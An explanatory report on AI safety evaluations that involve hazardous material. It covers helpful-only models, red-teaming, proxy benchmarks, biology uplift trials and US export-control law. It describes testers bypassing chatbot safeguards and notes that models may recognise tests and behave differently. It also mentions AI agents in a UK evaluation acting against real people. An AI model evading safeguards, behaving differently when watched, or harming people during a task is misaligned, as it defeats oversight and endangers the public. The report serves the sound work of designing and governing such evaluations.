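# AI safety evaluations that require handling hazardous material

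## Why testing for a danger can require the danger itself

AI safety evaluations test what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Developers run them before releasing a model and often afterwards, and governments and outside bodies run their own. Most need nothing dangerous, but a few need hazardous material, meaning anything that could itself do harm or that is unlawful to hold: expert knowledge about weapons, a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software), sexual images of children, or a model without its safeguards. Anyone who handles such material for a test takes on some of the danger the test is meant to measure, and is subject to laws that mostly predate this kind of work.

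Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on test results, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

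### What each kind of test needs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a weapon or a cyberattack. The evaluator (the person or body running the test) sets tasks and marks the results. In biology, the evaluator needs an answer key and questions that a specialist would find hard. On one test of troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, which Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model from 2025 outscored 94% of the experts. The answer key to a good test in a sensitive area is a compact, error-checked collection of expert advice, which makes it useful to an attacker as well as an examiner. In cybersecurity, the equivalent of the questions and answer key is vulnerable software and a working exploit for it.

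Red-teaming is deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its failures before others do. Unlike a fixed list of questions, red-teamers can adapt to the model they are testing. In November 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office had obtained detailed attack plans from four major chatbots despite their safety guardrails. Red-teamers may start with nothing hazardous, since the hazard often lies in what the model produces. If the attack works, the tester now has the dangerous instructions or malicious code. With an image model, the tester may have a picture that it is a crime to possess.

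Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, using its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its activations (the values it computes as it handles a particular input). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers with this access can look for internal patterns that correspond to lying or honesty, and can find dangerous abilities that questioning alone misses. The weights are hazardous because whoever holds them can run the model without supervision and alter it, including by training away its refusals. Interpretability work does not always require handing them over. A developer can let outsiders inspect some internals through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

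### Why evaluators ask for a model that does not refuse

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and many also add classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model replies. Suppose an evaluator asks a public chatbot about a dangerous pathogen and it declines. The model might know nothing about the pathogen, or it might know a great deal and have learned to withhold it. The difference hardly matters in ordinary use, but safeguards can fail. Bengio and colleagues judge that protections against harmful use have improved but remain imperfect. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can try to remove the protections altogether.

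Evaluators therefore ask for a helpful-only model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the classifiers to be turned off. Charnock and colleagues argue that guardrails can otherwise hide how capable the model is. They add that a company that reports results only with safeguards switched on can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once somebody bypassed them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stated in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) that developers frequently supply US government testers with models that have reduced or removed safeguards.

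Other evidence can help evaluators tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to answer. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator who can read it may see whether the model was refusing or struggling. Access to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, can show whether an instruction kept the model from answering. Neither fully replaces testing a model that tries to answer.

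A poor score from a helpful-only model is better evidence than a refusal, but it isn't proof. The testers may have prompted the model badly or given it too few tools. Bengio and colleagues mention reports of outside testers who added scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, and found stronger hacking abilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured. Models have also become better at recognizing when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

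It makes sense, then, to test both versions. Tests of the helpful-only model help estimate the damage that could follow if the safeguards failed, and tests of the release version indicate how hard it is to make them fail. But a helpful-only model is itself hazardous material. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use one for help with a cyberattack. They treat this as an extreme case and think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain the risk.

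### An imaginary biology evaluation

A US developer a few weeks from releasing a new model might want to know whether the model could help an untrained person produce a biological weapon. The outline below draws on *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), which describes how teams of biosecurity experts and red-teamers probe a model at each stage of weapons development.

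The team begins by writing down what kind of attacker it has in mind, what that person already knows, and where they would most likely get stuck without help. It also decides which dangerous tasks it can replace with proxy tasks, harmless ones that need similar skills. Specialists then draft short-answer questions, longer assignments that the model must carry out in several steps, and a marking guide for both. Some of these specialists work for an outside firm, and one is a Canadian citizen who works in the developer's California office.

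Next, the developer's engineers give the team access to a helpful-only version of the model. The team asks it each question many times, because its answers vary, and holds long conversations with it while posing as an attacker. Software records every exchange. The testers then try to get past the safeguards on the version the company plans to release, and note how much effort this takes. Experts score the answers using the guide and compare the scores with those of human specialists.

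Finally, the team writes a report for the executives who decide whether to release the model. If the model did worryingly well, safety engineers use the transcripts to build better filters, and the team tests again. The company briefly summarizes the evaluation in a system card, the document that commonly accompanies a new model. By then the evaluation has produced a lot of material, including the transcripts.

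| What is left | How hazardous it could be | Who is likely to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Moderately, since it identifies the steps that stop most attackers | The team and the developer's safety staff |
| Questions | Depends on their detail; a precise question can give away part of its answer | Specialists, outside firms, sometimes other evaluators |
| Answer key and marking guide | Highly, where they contain correct expert answers on sensitive steps | Question writers and markers |
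| Transcripts from the helpful-only model | Often the most hazardous item, especially if the answers are right | Markers, safety engineers, sometimes outside reviewers |
| Notes on how the safeguards failed | Highly, until the developer repairs them | Safety engineers, sometimes government testers |
| Scores | Slightly; a high score could point attackers to a useful model | Executives, governments, often the public |
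| Full report | Depends on how much it quotes from the items above | Executives, government testers, selected outsiders |
| Public summary | Slightly, after careful editing | Everyone |

The transcripts are hard to handle because nobody knows in advance what they will contain. Even if a question writer leaves out a sensitive detail, the model may supply it unasked. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a model trained only on public documents can still combine them into something that no single document contains, and that US export law may treat the result as controlled information. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so showing such a transcript to a Canadian specialist working there could count as an export to Canada.

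The transcripts need the most protection, but they are also what an independent reviewer would most like to read. An outsider who sees only a low score cannot easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers did a poor job of drawing it out. Charnock and colleagues recommend fuller disclosure to external evaluators partly for this reason, but they also warn that detailed transcripts might reveal information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards.

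### The evaluators and the rules they meet

Developers do much of this testing themselves. They have the closest access to their models and a stake in the results. They also bring in outside firms. Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights as examples in biosecurity, and specialist organizations such as METR and Apollo Research test models for other dangerous abilities. Academics also take part, sometimes by invitation and sometimes with only an ordinary customer's access.

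The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for testing in classified settings. Staff from elsewhere in government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Its members include the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It is uncertain how much of CAISI's work will be made public. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) responded to reports that CAISI had been instructed to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models.

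The NSA, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, gained a larger role in June 2026, when the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed it to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but the order creates no licensing requirement. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalized the voluntary framework in August without making it public. Defense One (2026) pointed out that "access" might mean anything from using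 a company's own service to running a copy of the model inside a government system.

Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the government's science and technology department. It has tested advanced models before release since November 2023, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the goodwill of the leading laboratories.

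Four kinds of rules apply to these evaluators. Criminal law forbids breaking into other people's computers and possessing child sexual abuse material, whatever the purpose of the AI model involved. Export and secrecy laws restrict who may receive certain information, based on nationality or security clearance. In the imaginary evaluation, they would apply as soon as the Canadian specialist joined the team. Biosecurity oversight by institutions and funders matters most when a study moves from computer work to laboratory experiments. Contracts bind nearly all evaluators, from outside firms that sign nondisclosure agreements to academics who accept a chatbot's terms of use.

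People disagree about whether these rules make the public safer. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export controls meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger, because they push companies to delay, narrow or skip the tests that would reveal a hazardous model. Others think the tests are risky enough to need firm rules. That view gained support when the UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. The institute describes the pause in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

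## Deciding whether a test needs the real hazard

Early in the imaginary biology evaluation, the team decided which dangerous tasks to replace with harmless ones. That decision largely determines how much hazardous material an evaluation produces and limits what the result can prove. Evaluators can choose from roughly five kinds of test, which the table lists from least to most hazardous.

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves open | Risk in running it |
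|---|---|---|---|
| Public multiple-choice questions | Whether a model lacks background knowledge | Whether a model that has the knowledge could help with a real project | Very low, if experts have screened the questions |
| Proxy tasks for the model alone | Whether a model can carry out work that needs similar skills | Whether the skill carries over to the dangerous task | Low |
| Uplift studies with harmless stand-ins | Whether people do better with the model than without it | Whether the gain holds for the dangerous task, for other users or for newer models | Low to moderate, since participants learn real skills and may use a model without its filters |
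| Private expert questions | Whether a model can solve practical problems that specialists find hard | Whether a novice would ask the right question or could use the answer | Moderate, since the answer key could leak |
| Tests on the real hazard | Whether the model's help with the dangerous task is correct | Whether anyone could carry out the plan | High, since a good answer is itself dangerous |

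These types of test overlap. A private question can be nearly as sensitive as the real hazard, and one evaluation often combines several types.

### Exam questions with the hazard removed

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) was an early public test of weapons-related knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe about 4,000 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop. They divided knowledge into three levels, from ordinary textbook science to information that would directly help someone build a weapon, and wrote questions only for the middle level. A question might cover a step before the dangerous one, a neighboring topic, or a single component.

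The team then screened its questions and immediately dropped any that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked every question in biology and chemistry, the fields that raised the most concern. Outside lawyers helped review the set against US export controls. The team also left some biology topics out entirely because it judged that it could not even list them in a public benchmark.

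This process left 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. The team tested two openly available models on them, and each scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the published ones. Scores on the two sets also stayed similar to each other after the team applied unlearning, a technique for removing knowledge from a model. This is direct evidence that the proxy tracked more hazardous knowledge, although the check covered only two fairly small models and compared one multiple-choice test with another.

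According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together in the right order. By 2026 low scores were rare. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78% to 86% for four models, where guessing would earn 25%. Because most capable models now score high, the benchmark can no longer offer reassurance, though developers still use it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, includes the chemistry questions, with a warning that they measure relevant knowledge and do not directly test the ability to develop or use a weapon.

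Later benchmarks tend to ask harder, more practical questions, which many developers keep private. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting exam on which o3 beat most experts. It requires a model to pick out every correct statement in a list, so guessing rarely works. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report 43.8% accuracy for the leading model and 22.1% for virologists answering within their own areas. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and away from attackers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality.

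The *BioTIER* benchmark (2026) tests whether models withhold biological information when a user asks for it directly, which provides evidence about their safeguards but little about their underlying knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI presents them as a measure of usefulness to scientists, but a reviewer could also take rising scores as a sign that models are getting better at tasks an attacker would want help with.

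### Why researchers fall back on harmless tasks

Evaluators can find out what a model knows by asking it questions, but to find out whether it can do something, or help a person do it, they have to set a task. The law is a serious obstacle to this kind of test. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons development, or publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Even a lawful study can create an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm.

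The difficulty is greatest for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Using the real hazard in such a study could amount to training people in weapons development. Researchers therefore often use what Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks", such as synthesizing a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the relevant data is classified, particularly data on how states use AI, so outsiders have little to check a proxy against. Chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones.

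Some proxy tasks involve only the model. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot, and the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Evaluators can repeat a task like this on each new model without handling anything dangerous. The result shows that a model can turn a plan into working instructions for a machine. Finding out whether an untrained person could do similar work by hand requires a separate study with people.

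### What the uplift studies found

"Uplift" is a loose term, and published uplift studies range from writing exercises to weeks of laboratory work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main label because the term specifies neither the design nor what the researchers measured.

Several early studies asked people to produce plans related to biological attacks, which is close to the real hazard, though only on paper. Chan and colleagues summarize two of them, one by OpenAI and one by RAND, a US research organization. OpenAI found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model.

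Later, smaller trials gave mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, with no formal statistical test. It also lists two laboratory pilots. Anthropic's, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. In the other, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common bacteria produce a marker substance. The results favored the AI group, but with five people in each arm, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

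In a larger study conducted entirely on screen, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, some public and some private, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition, participants had only the internet. In the other, they could also use several leading models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions, and the other 47 stayed in one. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%.

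Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

The benefit disappeared in one set of problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model's help to find it. The way researchers build a stand-in can remove the difficulty that a model would help with.

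The main evidence on hands-on work comes from a randomized trial that Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

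The stand-in was a set of tasks modeled on rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure. However, the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the procedures. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the novices' success or more than doubled it.

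The trial was the largest of its kind, but so few people finished the core tasks that it had little statistical power. Its designers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

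*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later examined the transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task, at which only 12 people in the AI group succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials, which made a lack of manual skill look like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

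Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. But wrong advice from the models caused some of the problems, and the researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about those now on sale.

### Where a proxy can mislead

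The main objection to proxies is that success on a harmless task may not predict success on a dangerous one. The on-screen and laboratory studies at least partly support this objection, since they took place at about the same time and used many of the same models. A reviewer who had seen only the on-screen result would probably have expected a large effect in the laboratory. Experts and experienced forecasters also expected a large effect in the Active Site trial, predicting that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group.

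Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. The statistics also differ, since 4.16 is an odds ratio and 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the gains on written problems did not fully carry over to laboratory work.

The laboratory stand-in also differs from a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would also have to obtain supplies and join the steps together, which would make success less likely than in the trial. Other differences favor the attacker. In METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors notes that people may take time to learn to use a new model well, and that outsiders may spend months building tools that make it more useful. The same author says it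 is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

The trial also involved only novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, partly because experts are hard to recruit and success on new research is hard to define.

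Biologists also disagree about how much protection a lack of practical skill provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that it is a weak barrier because the simplest kind of misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The Active Site trial offers some support for both sides. Hardly any participants completed the core tasks, but more than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

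### When a proxy result is enough

Defenders of proxies reply that a test that doesn't predict success can still rule out an ability or provide early warning of one. Both claims hold under certain conditions.

Failure on a proxy rules out the dangerous ability only if the proxy is easier than the dangerous task and tests a skill that task requires. For example, a model that does not understand basic virology is unlikely to guide anyone through advanced work. The evaluators must also have tried hard to draw out what the model can do. If the proxy is harder than the dangerous task, or just different, the model may have failed for a reason that would not hold an attacker back. And if an attacker could get the missing skill from another person or model, the finding is still true of the model but is weaker evidence about the danger.

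A trial that finds no significant uplift needs more careful interpretation, because a small or unlucky trial can miss a real effect. The Active Site result makes a very large benefit unlikely, since the top of the credible interval for a typical task was a 2.62-fold increase. It does not exclude a doubling, and it applies to novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

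For early warning, evaluators need a proxy that models will pass before they can do the dangerous task, and that some models still fail. A pass removes one reason to think the model is safe but doesn't show that it is dangerous, so the developer should then look more closely or strengthen its safeguards. WMDP could once separate models in this way, but nearly all capable models now do well on it, so another high score adds little information. METR describes the same change across biology benchmarks, which helped companies rule out risks while models scored below experts.

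How much a warning should worry anyone is a matter of judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial in which AI multiplied success by five. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The estimate rests on opinion, but it addresses how much a gain on harmless tasks would raise the risk of actual harm, which most proxy studies leave to the reader.

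### A decision rule for reviewers

A reviewer of a proposed hazardous test should first consider what decision the result will inform, such as whether a developer should add safeguards, relax them, or publish a model's weights. The proposal should name the decision and state which results would change it. If the developer would do the same thing whatever the test found, there is no case for using hazardous material.

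The reviewer should then ask whether a proxy could change the decision, as it often could. Suppose the developer in the imaginary evaluation plans to keep its model on its own servers. If the model fails an easier task that any attacker would have to complete, despite the testers' serious effort, the developer can reasonably stop testing. It can also stop if the model passes and it intends to respond with stronger safeguards, since proof of danger would lead to the same response. Several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without such proof.

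A developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes that developers keep using benchmarks on each model, with in-depth trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the benchmarks are still informative. This approach depends on the developer being able to reverse its decision, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a developer needs better evidence before releasing them.

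A proposal to use the real hazard should identify a specific fact that no harmless task can supply. That fact might be whether the model's advice is correct on a sensitive step that has no close harmless equivalent, or whether a proxy still tracks performance on the hazardous task, which Li and colleagues used their 122 withheld questions to check. The case for such a test is strongest when a model has passed the available proxies and its developer nevertheless wants to loosen the safeguards or publish the weights, because the public would then bear a risk that the proxies have not ruled out.

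Even when a test needs the real hazard, evaluators should use as little hazardous material as they need to answer the question. Asking a few questions whose answers specialists already know is safer than requesting a complete plan, and written answers are safer than laboratory work. Physical work with a dangerous agent would be far harder to justify, because it would mainly show whether people can carry out the procedures by hand, and evaluators can test much of that with harmless organisms at far lower risk.

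## Export controls and weapons law in biological and chemical testing

When a biology or chemistry test in the United States calls for expert answers about real hazards, export law partly governs who may read them, even if no person, file or model leaves the country. The developer in the imaginary evaluation runs its whole test in California, but its lawyers will still want to know the citizenship of everyone who opens the report.

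Two sets of federal regulations apply. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items. Both sets apply to information as well as goods, and violating either can bring civil or criminal penalties.

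### How sharing a file becomes an export

Lawyers first consider what the information is about. The EAR control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item on Commerce's control list. According to an older online essay, *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, the list covers dangerous pathogens, their genetic material, and the technology for developing or producing them. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a company's proprietary information on producing Nipah virus or ricin.

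The ITAR equivalent is "technical data", the information needed to make or use a military item. In biology, those items include agents designed or modified for military purposes. In chemistry, the State Department's munitions list includes nerve agents and other chemical weapons, while the EAR cover many of the chemicals used to make them.

An evaluation that follows a weapons project from start to finish may pass from the EAR to the ITAR. Questions about making a listed toxin would probably fall under the EAR, and questions about turning a pathogen into a military weapon could fall under the ITAR. Bloomfield and colleagues think that even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about such weaponization could require government authorization.

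Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that both definitions depend on what the information can be used for, regardless of whether a person or a model produced it. By the same logic, much of an evaluation report probably raises no legal problem. A table of scores does not help anyone produce a pathogen, though the answer key and the transcripts might.

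The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude "published" information and "fundamental research", which is roughly research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) exclude information in the "public domain" and general scientific principles. The ITAR exclusion is narrower. According to Just Security, it depends on particular channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published, whereas the EAR exclusion also covers information posted on an unrestricted public website.

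Confidential test results usually don't meet these conditions because the public cannot get them. An academic who signs a developer's nondisclosure agreement has accepted a restriction and may lose the protection that university research normally has. Just Security adds that a model's reply to one user is not a publication, even if anyone else could have asked the same question.

These exclusions fit badly with the precautions responsible testers take. Evaluators keep a dangerous answer secret to prevent misuse, but that secrecy is part of why export controls apply to it. The same answer might fall outside the EAR if it were posted on an open website, although that would be far more dangerous than showing it to a vetted colleague.

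The last step is to apply the deemed-export rule, which already affected the Canadian specialist in the hypothetical evaluation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the EAR version, which treats a release of technology or source code to a "foreign person" as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons, so a team of only citizens and green-card holders can share the report internally without triggering the rule.

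Whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export depends on the meaning of "release". Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. On that reading, an export occurs when a Canadian specialist reads an answer from the model that contains controlled information, not when the specialist receives a login.

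Identifying the controlled answers is slow. Just Security estimates that deciding whether a piece of information is controlled typically takes an expert hours. If the team asks the model 200 questions ten times each, it has 2,000 answers to classify. Few companies would classify them one by one in the weeks before a release. It is much easier to treat the whole collection as controlled, or to let only US citizens and permanent residents see it.

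### One report, three colleagues

Suppose the team's finished report quotes several of the model's best answers. Three colleagues need to read it: a Canadian, a Briton and an Indian, all working in the United States on temporary visas. The lawyers mark some passages as controlled under the EAR, others under the ITAR, and the rest as uncontrolled.

For the EAR passages, they turn to the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls to keep chemical and biological weapons from spreading. Its participants agree on common guidelines and control lists (SIPRI, 2025). According to Bloomfield et al., the EAR require no license to share certain biological technologies with the group's 43 members. Canada and Britain have taken part since the group began in 1985, and India joined in January 2018, so all three colleagues come from member countries.

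The ITAR passages are harder to share. The ITAR exempt some transfers to Canada, Britain and Australia, but not transfers of controlled information about biological agents, so all three colleagues would need authorization from DDTC.

| Colleague | Passages under the EAR | Passages under the ITAR | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | Probably no license, through the Australia Group route | DDTC authorization, since the Canadian exemption leaves out biological agents | None for the EAR passages if the route applies; a month or more for the ITAR passages |
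| British | Probably no license, by the same route; an exception for government work might also help a UK AISI employee | DDTC authorization, since the British exemption leaves out biological agents | The same |
| Indian | Probably no license, by the same route | DDTC authorization, with no country exemption to consider | The same |

The license-free route covers only certain biological technologies. To check whether it applies, lawyers have to match each passage to an entry on the control list and each country to the country groups in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They also need to know about a person's earlier citizenships. An Indian-born British citizen generally counts as British under the EAR, but the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) also take earlier citizenships into account.

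If the license-free route does not cover a passage, the team can look for an exception. License Exception GOV, the one most relevant to testing, allows transfers to a foreign government agency that needs the information for official use and is working with the United States or an ally on biodefense or on stopping the spread of weapons. That might cover a British government tester but would not cover an Indian scientist at a private firm. Without an exception, the team would have to apply to BIS for a license. Bloomfield and colleagues say a first license from either BIS or DDTC can take a month or more, but they cite no licensing statistics for either agency.

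Both agencies can also issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people or organizations. A large developer that regularly works with the same specialists could apply once, well before it has a model to test. This weakens the argument from delay, at least for companies that plan ahead. Such an authorization helps less when, after a surprising result, the team needs a specialist it has never worked with.

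The EAR are a smaller obstacle for colleagues from allied countries than the deemed-export rule first suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with a Canadian in Manhattan and a Briton in Palo Alto, but they also say that many such exports need no license. The more serious difficulties concern specialists from outside the Australia Group and anything the ITAR control. A South African colleague, for example, might need a license for passages that colleagues from allied countries could read without one.

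The team could immediately circulate a second version of the report without the ITAR passages, but those passages may contain the answers that most need an expert's opinion, and the best expert may be foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a paper in *Science*, written by researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed and helped to fix a weakness in how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

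Just Security recommends a "technology control plan", which universities, national laboratories and defense companies already use. The plan sets out who may see which files and includes staff screening, training, logs and audits. It lets a company employ foreign specialists on most of a project while keeping controlled files from those who lack authorization, but it does not replace a license. Under such a plan, the imaginary developer would classify the questions before the test begins and send the most sensitive ones, with their answers, to a smaller group.

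### When testing might count as assisting

A team of US citizens would avoid the deemed-export rule but would still be subject to another part of the EAR. A Biden-era article from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes this rule, which bars "US persons" from supporting the development, production or use of chemical or biological weapons without a license. "Support" includes any service that may assist or benefit the forbidden activity. The rule applies even when the information is published or comes from fundamental research, because it restricts activities rather than the sharing of information.

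The definition of a US person is also broad, covering US companies, citizens, permanent residents and, according to CSET, anyone in the United States. The Canadian specialist in California therefore counts as a US person when she writes the next question, even though she counts as a foreign person when a colleague shows her a transcript.

Bloomfield and colleagues say the prohibition should not cover a red-teamer who persuades a model to describe how someone might modify a pathogen for use as a weapon, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. Read literally, the prohibition could seem to cover this, but theirs is the more natural reading. There is no weapons project for the tester to assist, and the model's answer goes to people who want to stop the model from giving it again.

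But the wording leaves some doubt because, according to CSET, the EAR's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and people cannot escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts. A tester who was careless with a detailed answer might worry about both points. Lawyers also describe the rule's geographic reach differently. CSET lists activities entirely within the United States that involve no foreign person among those that the EAR and ITAR do not or could not cover. Bloomfield and colleagues say the bar applies to helping a weapons project anywhere, including inside the United States. A researcher who is unsure which reading is right and could face prison may well choose a different question for the model.

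A related ITAR rule on "defense services" forbids giving a foreign person unauthorized help or training in developing, producing or using a military item. CSET gives the example of a US person who uses an AI system to help a foreigner build a better weapon. That is very different from marking a model's answers, but a US specialist would be wise to get legal advice before teaching a foreign colleague how to judge answers about military agents.

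Two treaties underlie these regulations, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The biological treaty forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The chemical treaty treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as research or protection, and held in amounts that fit that purpose. Both treaties also forbid states to help others acquire such weapons.

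The risk of the inadvertent violation that Bengio and colleagues warn about appears small for tests done only on a computer. The treaties bind governments, which then pass their own criminal laws, and mainly cover biological agents, chemicals and weapons. A red-teamer who collects a model's answers in order to block them makes none of these and has a protective purpose. The US statute implementing the biological treaty explicitly allows protective work and bona fide research. Evaluators have no equally clear assurance under the EAR's bar on assistance.

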